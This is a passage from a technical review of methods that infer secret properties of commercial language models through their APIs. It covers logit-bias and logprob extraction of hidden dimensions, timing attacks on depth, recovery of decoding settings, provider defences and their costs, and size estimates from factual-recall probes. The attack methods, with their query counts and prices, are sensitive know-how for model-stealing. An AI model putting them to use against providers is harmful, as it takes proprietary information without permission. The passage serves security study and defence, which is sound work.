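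The weakest step is the assumption that the model's dimension is a power of two. Several models don't fit that pattern, including OpenAI's own babbage-002, with 1,536 dimensions, and two of the four LLaMA sizes, with 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement is much stronger evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650 than for a dimension of 4,096.

Finlayson and colleagues also guessed from the width that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with 4,096 dimensions. They added that the total could be much higher if GPT-3.5 was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

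OpenAI never published the number for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The value it confirmed privately to Carlini and colleagues is for other versions of GPT-3.5, so even publishing that value might not settle the number for this version. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, leaving outsiders little chance to repeat the measurement.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. Anthropic had never offered it, so its API was not vulnerable. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover full responses without logit bias. Removing it would hurt developers who use it to keep a model from producing certain words, to restrict it to a fixed set of answers, or to imitate the effect of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of forbidden tokens as a compromise, which would preserve some of these uses.

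OpenAI and Google chose to restrict the use of logit bias and logprobs together. After OpenAI's change, a bias could still alter the chosen token but no longer affected the logprobs in the reply. This makes extraction more expensive without ruling it out, because a customer can still learn about the logits by observing which bias changes the chosen token. Carlini and colleagues compared several methods by how closely the recovered logits agreed with the true ones:

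| What the reply contains | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, one used as a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs, all used for new tokens | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only, with biases limited to 0 and −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only, simplest method | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only, best method | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Without logprobs, the best method needs about 15 times as many queries and loses five bits of precision, which makes the typical error about 32 times larger. The remaining 18 bits still distinguish about 260,000 levels. The method in the second row is better in theory because it uses all five logprobs for new tokens, but in practice it amplifies rounding errors, so the researchers had to repeat queries and still got a less precise result.

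Carlini and colleagues estimated the difference in cost at about a factor of ten. Finlayson and colleagues, who assumed the simplest search, estimated a larger difference of $16,384 versus $512 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. They also warned that the expense protects a model only until someone pays for a complete set of responses and publishes it. Others can then work out any new response from about 4,096 logits instead of 100,000.

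Adding enough random noise to the logits would also work as a defense, but it would make the model less useful to everyone. Noise hides the weights better than it hides the dimension, as Khilar found in a toy model.

A provider could limit the number of biased requests for any one prompt, so that nobody collects h logits. The limit must not depend on the model's real dimension, or it would reveal that dimension. The provider would also have to store every customer's requests and pool the records of all customers, to stop one person from spreading the requests over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues consider this a significant privacy risk. They also doubt that software could reliably detect suspicious patterns of queries, because attackers have often evaded earlier systems of this kind.

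A provider can also disguise a model's hidden dimension, as Carlini and colleagues did when they made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. This requires no retraining and barely changes the model's predictions, but it would mislead honest auditors as much as attackers.

Changing the architecture would remove the cause of the weakness. One proposal adds a nonlinear step to the output layer, with an intermediate list of numbers longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have more than 10 billion entries. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs without the bottleneck, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

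The two teams disagree about whether providers should stop the leak. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability. Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep it, because customers can use it to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. They also argue that knowing the dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better model.

### Who still returns logprobs in late 2026

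Access to logprobs has shrunk since 2024, for reasons that may have little to do with extraction. OpenAI restricts logprobs when a model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still listed both features in November 2026, with biases from −100 to 100 and up to 20 logprobs per position, though it noted that support differs between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use logprobs, temperature and top-p only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2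 Sol also reject it. OpenAI's strongest models therefore return no logprobs.

Logit bias is not on the list of settings to leave out, so it is unclear whether the newest models accept it. This matters because the rounding leak described in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* needs only a bias and the chosen token.

When OpenAI returns logprobs, it gives the chosen token's logprob as the placeholder −9999 if that token is not among the 20 most probable. Using a bias to force an unlikely token into the answer therefore no longer reveals that token's logprob, provided that biases still have no effect on the listed logprobs.

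The API has not always behaved as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models in spring 2026 with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and produced a server error when asked for two or more. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 could return 20 but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Google began withdrawing logprobs from Gemini within about a year of announcing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, July 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how to measure a model's confidence, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had them and that Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

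Developers broadly agree that newer Gemini models don't return logprobs. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer says that requests to two preview models worked until one day they began to fail with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". Another adds that Gemini 2.5 stopped as well. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got no logprobs from either model but still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's newer interface also lacks the settings for requesting them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

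Anthropic's position is the simplest, since Claude has never returned logprobs.

| Models | Logprobs in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning turned off | OpenAI's documentation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Developers' tests |
| Gemini 2.5 | Conflicting reports | Developers' tests |
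| Claude | No | Published research |

Research papers often describe more generous access. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of how much training data leaks through APIs, treats the top 20 probabilities as what a typical commercial API returns. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), whose method needs logprobs to detect a hidden watermark, lists OpenAI, Gemini and a hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi as offering up to 20. Both papers describe what an interface can return, but a given model may not return it.

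Counts also depend on whether they cover vendors or models. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that 8 of 14 major vendors returned token scores. A vendor counts if any of its models returns scores, even if its best model doesn't. The paper calls these scores logits, although commercial APIs normally return logprobs.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned 5 per position, xAI returned 8, and the others returned 20. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it predates several of the changes at OpenAI and Google.

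Developers who relied on logprobs have lost a convenient measure of a model's confidence in its answers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which works on any API that returns text.

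## Tests on models whose details are known

The extractions that OpenAI confirmed relied on logit bias, which let the user bring any chosen token into the reply. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues measured how much an outsider can learn without logit bias. They tested their method, NightVision, on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters and compared each estimate with the published design. Two studies from 2023 used the same kind of check on decoding parameters.

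### The access that NightVision assumes

NightVision needs a temperature setting, the time until the first token arrives and the logprob of each token the model chooses. It doesn't use logit bias or logprobs for alternative tokens.

According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now offer no more than this. Some models still return more, and others return no logprobs at all, so NightVision as published does not work on them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 models return a logprob for the chosen token and an empty list of alternatives, which is exactly the access NightVision assumes.

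### How repeated sampling replaces logit bias

The rank method needs a table of logprobs with more prompts and more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. If researchers can't use logit bias to get the logprob of any token they choose, they see a token's logprob only when the model samples that token, so they have to repeat each prompt until enough different tokens have appeared.

In the tea example, "sea" has a probability of 3% and appears about once in 31 tries. At a temperature of 2, its probability rises to 10%. Most tokens in a real vocabulary are far less likely than that, and raising the temperature doesn't always increase their probability enough. Ellis and colleagues show one prompt for which a temperature of 2 reduces the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%. For a prompt with a more predictable continuation, it falls only from 95% to 34%. The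 researchers therefore used inputs whose continuations were hard for the model to predict.

Different prompts also produce different tokens, which leaves gaps in the table. The researchers removed the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until the table was complete. They call the remaining tokens the common set.

There is also a proof of how many tries are enough when every token is equally likely. The number per prompt grows in proportion to the vocabulary size and to the logarithm of the number of prompts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, it is about 990,000. The experiments used 20,000 prompts and up to a million tries for each, or up to 20 billion tries for a single model.

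The resulting count is much less clear than in 2024. With nearly complete responses, the singular values drop sharply at the hidden dimension. In NightVision's tables, they decline smoothly into rounding noise because the models ran in a 16-bit format with only about three significant decimal digits. A program therefore finds the point where the curve bends most and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128, since developers usually choose sizes that are round numbers in binary.

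For OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute AI2, the program narrowed the search to between 3,585 and 4,730, a range that includes the true dimension of 4,096. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimension, but the program searched too low, between 1,655 and 3,077, because even a million tries per prompt had not produced enough data to expose all of that model's dimensions.

### How close the estimates came

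NightVision's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. They were exact for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. The worst estimates, for models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, were off by 49% to 64%.

Developers reuse a few popular sizes, so these figures should be compared with the results of simple guessing. Of the 32 models in the paper's list, 11 have a hidden dimension of 2,048. Guessing 2,048 every time, without querying any of the models, would have been exactly right 11 times, with an average error of about 41%. NightVision cut the average error by almost half but was exactly right less often.

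The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this design exposes a model's dimensions with fewer samples. Size could also explain the difference. None of the mixture-of-experts models they tested has a hidden dimension above 2,048, and estimating smaller dimensions takes fewer samples in any design.

### Why response time reveals depth

Before a model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. In each layer, a step called attention compares the tokens of the prompt with one another. Doubling the length of the prompt makes about four times as many comparisons, and each comparison takes longer if the hidden dimension is larger. The layers run one after another, so a model with more layers takes longer. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues approximate the time to the first token as

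T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers (the depth), ℓ the length of the prompt, and d the hidden dimension. β depends on the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay. The researchers worked out β and α from models of known depth, then timed the target model on prompts of many lengths and solved for L.

Two models with the same hidden dimension, run on the same machine, can be compared directly. If one has 32 layers and the other's time rises 1.5 times as steeply, the other should have about 48. The formula multiplies the number of layers, L, by the hidden dimension, d, so timing alone reveals only their product. If the estimate of d is 20% too low, the estimate of L comes out 25% too high.

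Width and depth together give a rough parameter count. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula in the paper reduces to about

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The first term counts the weights that convert tokens into numbers and back, and the second counts the weights in the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 128,256 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, this gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct.

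The same proportions badly underestimate the size of a mixture-of-experts model. They give 3.2 billion parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion because each of its layers contains 128 separate experts. The researchers used a model's real proportions where they had them and the Llama values otherwise, but an outsider can't look up the proportions of a secret model.

When the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an error that large would give an estimate of about 4 or 12 billion. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5 7B, which were off by about 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count.

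The researchers also ran the whole procedure using NightVision's own estimates of the hidden dimension, on a slightly different selection of larger models. The average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count.

Timing works poorly on small models because attention doesn't dominate their running time, and its errors there often exceeded 100%. It also failed on two Granite models that accept only 4,096 tokens, too few for the attention step to stand out. The Qwen3.5 models needed a separate value of β because the formula doesn't account for some of their layers, which use a form of attention whose computation doesn't grow with the square of the prompt length. An outsider would have to know the model's family to choose the right β.

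### What the measurement costs

The timing measurements take about 10 million tokens, and using more hardly improved the results. Estimating the hidden dimension of a model with billions of parameters takes over 200 billion tokens, which costs over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. The median budget was about 400 billion tokens, or $400,000.

The strongest models cost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the input price alone, 200 billion tokens would cost $1.6 million. About one token in 40 is output in NightVision's largest runs, which would raise the total to nearly $1.8 million. Claude is included here only to compare prices, since it returns no logprobs.

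In 2024, Carlini and colleagues spent between $1 and $800 per model to extract the hidden dimensions that OpenAI then confirmed. Even at $1 per million tokens, NightVision costs 250 times as much as the most expensive of those extractions, and its result is approximate.

Ellis and colleagues make their own comparison in tokens instead of dollars. Where NightVision's estimate was within 30% of the true hidden dimension, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a 2024 method that combines logit bias with a single logprob. This comparison favours NightVision, because they count the tokens the older method would use to get logits for the entire vocabulary. Logits for slightly more vocabulary entries than the model has hidden dimensions would have been enough.

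The number of requests is an obstacle too. At 40 tokens per request, 200 billion tokens would require 5 billion requests, which would take 58 days at 1,000 requests per second. The researchers say that more efficient methods may exist, so these figures apply to NightVision and aren't a minimum for every method.

### What carries over to a closed model

The softmax bottleneck applies to both closed and open models whose last step is linear. NightVision's tests show that an API can leak information about the hidden dimension even when it returns one logprob at a time. Removing logit bias therefore made measuring that dimension expensive and imprecise, but not impossible.

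The accuracy figures are harder to apply to other models. None of the 32 models has more than 30 billion parameters or a hidden dimension above 4,096. A larger dimension requires a larger common set and more samples, and with too few samples the estimate can be far too low, as it was for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also chose the program's settings using seven other models, all from the SmolLM, Qwen and Granite families. Most of the 32 test models come from the same three families, so the results are weaker evidence of the program's accuracy on an unfamiliar design.

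Timing estimates depend even more on the test conditions. Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single graphics processor and sent one request at a time. When they calibrated on one type of processor and tested on another, the average error stayed at about 50%, but the calibration used known models running on the same platform as the target. A commercial provider may split a model across many processors and serve many customers at once. OpenAI also caches parts of prompts by default on its recent models, which can shorten the response time when a prompt repeats earlier text. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the timing estimates in varied serving environments or on deployed mixture-of-experts models.

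Reasoning also makes testing harder, because a model's hidden reasoning can differ each time, which can change the probabilities for the first visible token. The researchers turned off reasoning in the Qwen models so that every sample came from the same set of probabilities.

For a closed model, an outsider would get a single estimate with nothing to check it against. The estimate might be exact, as it was for 4 of the open models, or off by more than half, and the outsider couldn't tell which from the average error of 23%.

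### The traces that decoding parameters leave

Decoding parameters are easier to recover because they directly affect how often each token appears. Temperature, top-k and top-p each change these frequencies differently, and a user can estimate the frequencies by repeating a prompt many times and counting the answers.

Temperature changes the ratio between two tokens. Without it, "cup" is 2.72 times as likely as "pot" in the tea example. At a temperature of 0.5, it is 7.39 times as likely. Naseh and colleagues prove that

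τ = ln(p₁ / p₂) / ln(p₁′ / p₂′)

where τ is the temperature, p₁ and p₂ are the model's original probabilities for two tokens, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the probabilities after decoding, estimated by counting. In the tea example, the logarithm of 2.72 is 1 and that of 7.39 is 2, so τ is 0.5. The formula still works if the system also uses top-k or top-p, because both rescale the remaining tokens by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

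Top-k limits the number of different tokens that can appear. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked to name random capital letters but only ever produces ten of the 26. The model might give the other 16 almost no probability, or the decoding algorithm might cut them off. If a question with many more plausible answers also produces exactly ten different tokens, top-k is the likely reason.

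With top-p, the number of different tokens varies with the question. Ippolito and colleagues compared a question about adverbs, which had 504 possible answers, with one about months, which had 13 because the model also named Ramadan. Top-p usually produces more different answers for adverbs than for months, while top-k produces the same number for both as long as k is no larger than 13.

Top-p also makes every token it keeps more frequent by the same factor. With p = 0.9, the tea example keeps "cup", "pot" and "sink", which together had 97% of the probability. The share of "cup" rises from 64% to 67%, and dividing its old probability by the new one gives 0.97. This is the total probability of the kept tokens, which can be higher than p. Any p from 0.89 to 0.96 would keep the same three tokens, so we can't tell those values apart using this prompt. With a real vocabulary, the total is usually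 much closer to p because each extra token adds little probability.

Naseh and colleagues also covered systems that always return the same answer to the same prompt because they don't pick tokens at random. Some of these use greedy search, which never revises a word. When the researchers extended the text "Students opened their" one word at a time, greedy search went from "doors to the public" to "doors to the public on Friday". Others use beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one, so earlier words can change as the text gets longer. Beam search also gave "doors to the public" at first, but it switched to "doors for the first time" when it had one more word to generate.

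### How well the settings could be recovered

Because Naseh and colleagues had chosen the decoding settings themselves, they could check their estimates, most of which were very close:

| Model | Setting | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Temperature, with top-k of 30 | 0.85 | 0.857 |
| GPT-2 | Top-p | 0.90 | 0.899 |
| GPT-2 | Top-k and top-p together | 40 and 0.80 | 35 and 0.833 |
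| GPT-3 | Temperature | 0.80 | 0.795 |
| GPT-3 | Top-p | 0.90 | 0.903 |
| GPT-Neo | Temperature | 0.90 | 0.915 |
| GPT-Neo | Top-p | 0.90 | 0.910 |

They also simulated 100 services with randomly chosen decoding algorithms and identified the type correctly every time. A thousand answers were too few for a good estimate of temperature, but 10,000 were enough. For top-k alone, they used 700 queries when k was 30 and 8,000 when it was 100, because the least likely tokens take more queries to appear.

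The worst case, with top-k and top-p combined, took about 400,000 queries of five tokens each. At the GPT-3 prices of the time, these 2 million tokens cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40, depending on the model version, compared with $63,000 for the human judges in the paper's example.

These low costs assume that the outsider knows the probabilities the model produces before decoding. The formulas for temperature and top-p require these probabilities for at least the two most probable tokens. Detecting greedy search or finding k doesn't require them.

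Naseh and colleagues describe several sources for these probabilities. GPT-3's API returned them directly at the time. If a product uses a public model without further training, an outsider can run the same model and read the probabilities. A hidden system prompt changes them, but the researchers found its effect is small when a long text on the same subject follows it. If the company has trained the model further, the outsider would first need a close copy, and the researchers knew of no successful method for copying models that write open-ended text.

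Their proposed defence replaces one token in ten with another of the most probable tokens, which distorts the counts. This raised the estimates to 1.07 for a true temperature of 0.9 and to 0.90 for a true top-p of 0.8. The researchers measured the damage to the text with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, and found that it rose by 0.2% to 9% on 150 story prompts.

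That test provides little evidence about other uses. A 100-token answer would contain about ten replaced tokens, which may not matter in a story but could easily break a program or change a number in a calculation.

Ippolito and colleagues developed similar methods independently. They tested 100 simulated systems per model, with values of k from 1 to 500, and estimated k to within 5 in 71% to 81% of cases. They found the exact value in 44% of cases for the largest GPT-2 model and in none for BLOOM 3B, another open model. Most mistakes came at high values of k, which few applications use.

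The estimates of p were best when the reference probabilities came from the same model that produced the answers. With GPT-3 as the reference, the estimates improved for GPT-3 but became worse for every other model. An outsider who picks the wrong reference can therefore get a value that looks precise but is incorrect.

### The attempt on ChatGPT

Ippolito and colleagues also tried their method on ChatGPT, whose settings they didn't know. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers.

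Chance is unlikely to explain the missing numbers. The paper lists 115 samples for this question, and in 115 rolls of a fair 20-sided die, any given number has only about a 0.3% chance of never appearing. However, the model may not treat all 20 numbers as equally likely. If training had made it avoid six of them, the answers would look the same without any top-p cut-off.

The researchers estimated p from four questions:

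| Question | Answers collected | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 200 | 0.84 |
| Dates | 125 | 0.74 |
| 20-sided die | 115 | 0.79 |
| 100-sided die | 500 | 0.86 |

The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used those of the GPT-3 version whose answers most resembled ChatGPT's. Their estimates of p average 0.81 but differ by up to 0.12, so at least some of them must be wrong if ChatGPT used a single value of p throughout.

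Ippolito and colleagues say that they cannot validate their top-p estimate for ChatGPT. They list other possible causes of the result, such as the service reusing stored answers or running different models on different servers. They also collected the data from two versions of ChatGPT, released in December 2022 and January 2023. The method had worked on systems with known settings and produced a plausible number for ChatGPT, but OpenAI never confirmed that ChatGPT used top-p at all.

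### What current APIs fix, hide or let customers set

Both decoding studies date from when developers could usually choose these settings. Providers have since removed many of them, especially on models that reason before they answer.

Anthropic has restricted developers' control over sampling in steps. In 2025, it let developers set either temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. For Claude Fable 5.2, it now tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. The model also determines when reasoning is useful, and developers cannot turn that off.

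OpenAI still documents temperatures from 0 to 2 and a top-p setting, but many of its models reject them. A developer's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow these settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when reasoning is off. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to different model APIs, reports that GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while reasoning.

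Sometimes an error message reveals a model's fixed temperature, so there is no need to estimate it from thousands of samples. A developer in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano and received a reply that the model supports only the default of 1.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that two of Google's newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature, top-p and top-k settings without reporting an error. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets all three for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

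| Models | Temperature, top-p and top-k | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit them; some values cause an error | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | No temperature while reasoning | LiteLLM |
| GPT-5 nano | Temperature fixed at 1 | Developer's test |
| GPT-5.2 | Temperature and top-p allowed with reasoning off | Developer's table |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Schmalbach |
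| Gemini 3.5 Flash | All three appear in sample code | Google Cloud |

These changes leave less to steal. Naseh and colleagues were concerned with companies that build products on someone else's model and tune the decoding settings themselves. If the provider fixes those settings, a competitor can get the same ones by using the same model. The provider may still apply a top-p or top-k value that it doesn't publish.

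Secret settings therefore remain mainly in products that run on open-weight models or on APIs that still accept the parameters. If outsiders can identify the open-weight model behind such a product, they can run a copy to get its inner probabilities, which are the hardest requirement to meet for a closed model.

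## Estimates of model size from what a model remembers

Some of the strongest commercial models return no logprobs, so NightVision can't measure them. Two studies from 2026 use only the text of a model's answers to test how much it has memorised, then infer how many parameters it needs to hold that much.

### Why stored facts take up parameters

A model can multiply two numbers by following a general procedure, and better training can fit that procedure into fewer parameters. But no procedure gives the year the town of Eliot, Maine was founded (1810), so a model that reliably answers correctly without looking it up must have stored the year in its weights.

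Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the information in a founding year at about 9 bits, because the plausible years from 1500 to 2025 are roughly 500 possibilities. For the capacity of a parameter, he relies on two measurements from 2025. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models trained on synthetic facts store about 2 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. This gives a lower bound on size:

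N ≥ B / c

where N is the number of parameters, B the total information in the stored facts, and c the capacity of one parameter, both in bits.

The bound alone is far too low to be useful. A test of 1,400 facts at 9 bits each contains 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each, while the smallest model Li tested has 135 million parameters. The test is informative only as a sample of everything the model has stored. Web text mentions a few things constantly and most things rarely, so a model that can answer questions about very obscure places has probably stored a huge number of better-known facts too. Nobody can count them all, so researchers compare the model's score with the scores of open-weight models.

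Unlike the inequality, that comparison is valid only if the hidden model had similar training data to the open ones and is about as willing to answer.

There is good evidence that facts don't compress the way skills do. On reasoning tests, new open models match much larger old ones. Li looked for the same trend in factual recall across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

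### From 1,400 questions to a size

Li published his test in April 2026 and revised it in July. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The first and easiest tier has a question about the capital of Norway, the third has one about the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the seventh has one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions. The harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists, because a language model can't write questions about facts it hasn't stored.

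Six landmark models set the tiers, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that defeated all six. Li removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong, then averaged each model's accuracy over the seven tiers. A straight line through the results of 93 open-weight models gives

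A = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + 0.242

where A is the accuracy as a fraction and N the number of parameters in billions. The line predicts 56% for a model with 100 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. To estimate a hidden model's size, Li puts its accuracy into the equation and solves for N.

Size explains 91% of the variation in these models' scores (R² = 0.910). Li also left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

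These figures flatter the method, because Li first excluded models that refused unusually often or whose later training had damaged their recall. His test for a trend over time used 100 open models, which must include at least seven of the excluded ones, and there size alone explained 81.5% of the variation. His full results contain some very accurate estimates and some very poor ones:

| Open-weight model | Actual parameters | Estimate |
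|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 642 billion |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 58 billion |

For closed models, Li reports bands and calls the result "effective knowledge capacity", measured in the parameters of an equivalent open model. He gives the higher-scoring version of each model, with or without reasoning:

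| Closed model | Accuracy | 90% band for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 1.7 to 17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
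| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 0.2 to 1.9 trillion |

The estimates in the upper rows are outside the range of the open models. The largest of these models has 1.6 trillion parameters, while the midpoint of the band for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion. Li warns that estimates above a trillion are less certain than the bands show.

The score's design adds to the problem. GPT-5.5 answers at least 95% of the questions in each of the first five tiers, so a larger model could gain little there. The straight line can continue only if scores in the last two tiers start rising steeply with size, but they hardly rose among the open models. Li expects each tier to follow an S-shaped curve, with the hardest tiers rising last, but no open model is large enough to test this for the seventh tier.

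### The dispute over the scoring

The April version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two main faults.

One was in the scoring. The April version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero in a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same gap in accuracy corresponds to a larger gap in size.

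The other fault was in the questions, 131 of which Sturb and LawrenceC flagged as ambiguous or wrong out of 1,400. Of those, 86 were about researchers who share a name with another researcher. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC take the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models, and they don't present 1.5 trillion as the true size. They still consider the core idea sound, and the finding that factual recall doesn't improve over time at a given model size held in all their tests.

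A commenter objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that the corrected one predicts the known models less well. That is true, but a good fit to known models doesn't show which formula is right for the unknown ones. In a reply posted as bojieli, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring and on which open models he used for calibration. He had chosen the settings that best fitted the open models. He also said that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

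In July, Li dropped the penalty, so a wrong answer and a refusal now both score zero and no score can be negative. This removes the inconsistency, but the estimates still depend on the choice of penalty and floor. In the revised data, other choices give GPT-5.5 anywhere from 972 billion to 4.9 trillion parameters, although the settings that produce the lowest figures fit the open models worse.

### Refusals that look like a smaller model

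Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% without reasoning, and its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 61.9%. The fitted line rises by 0.159 for every tenfold increase in size, which is also the average of the slopes Li found for the separate tiers. A drop of 0.057 therefore corresponds to a factor of

10^(0.057 / 0.159) ≈ 2.3

Taken literally, the estimates imply that Opus shrank from 538 billion parameters to 236 billion within one version. Li rejects this reading because the later Opus models refuse far more often, and a refusal is scored the same as not knowing the answer. But he can't rule out a smaller model, because nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Opus 4.8 has stored the facts it declines to give.

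Other Claude results show how large the effect can be. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. Opus 4.1 scored 56.1% with reasoning off and 70.7% with it on, so the equation gives estimates of about 100 billion and 850 billion parameters for the same model.

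Penalising wrong answers favours models that refuse to answer more often. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. Both scoring rules fit the open models about equally well. Li treats his estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

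### Differences in training data

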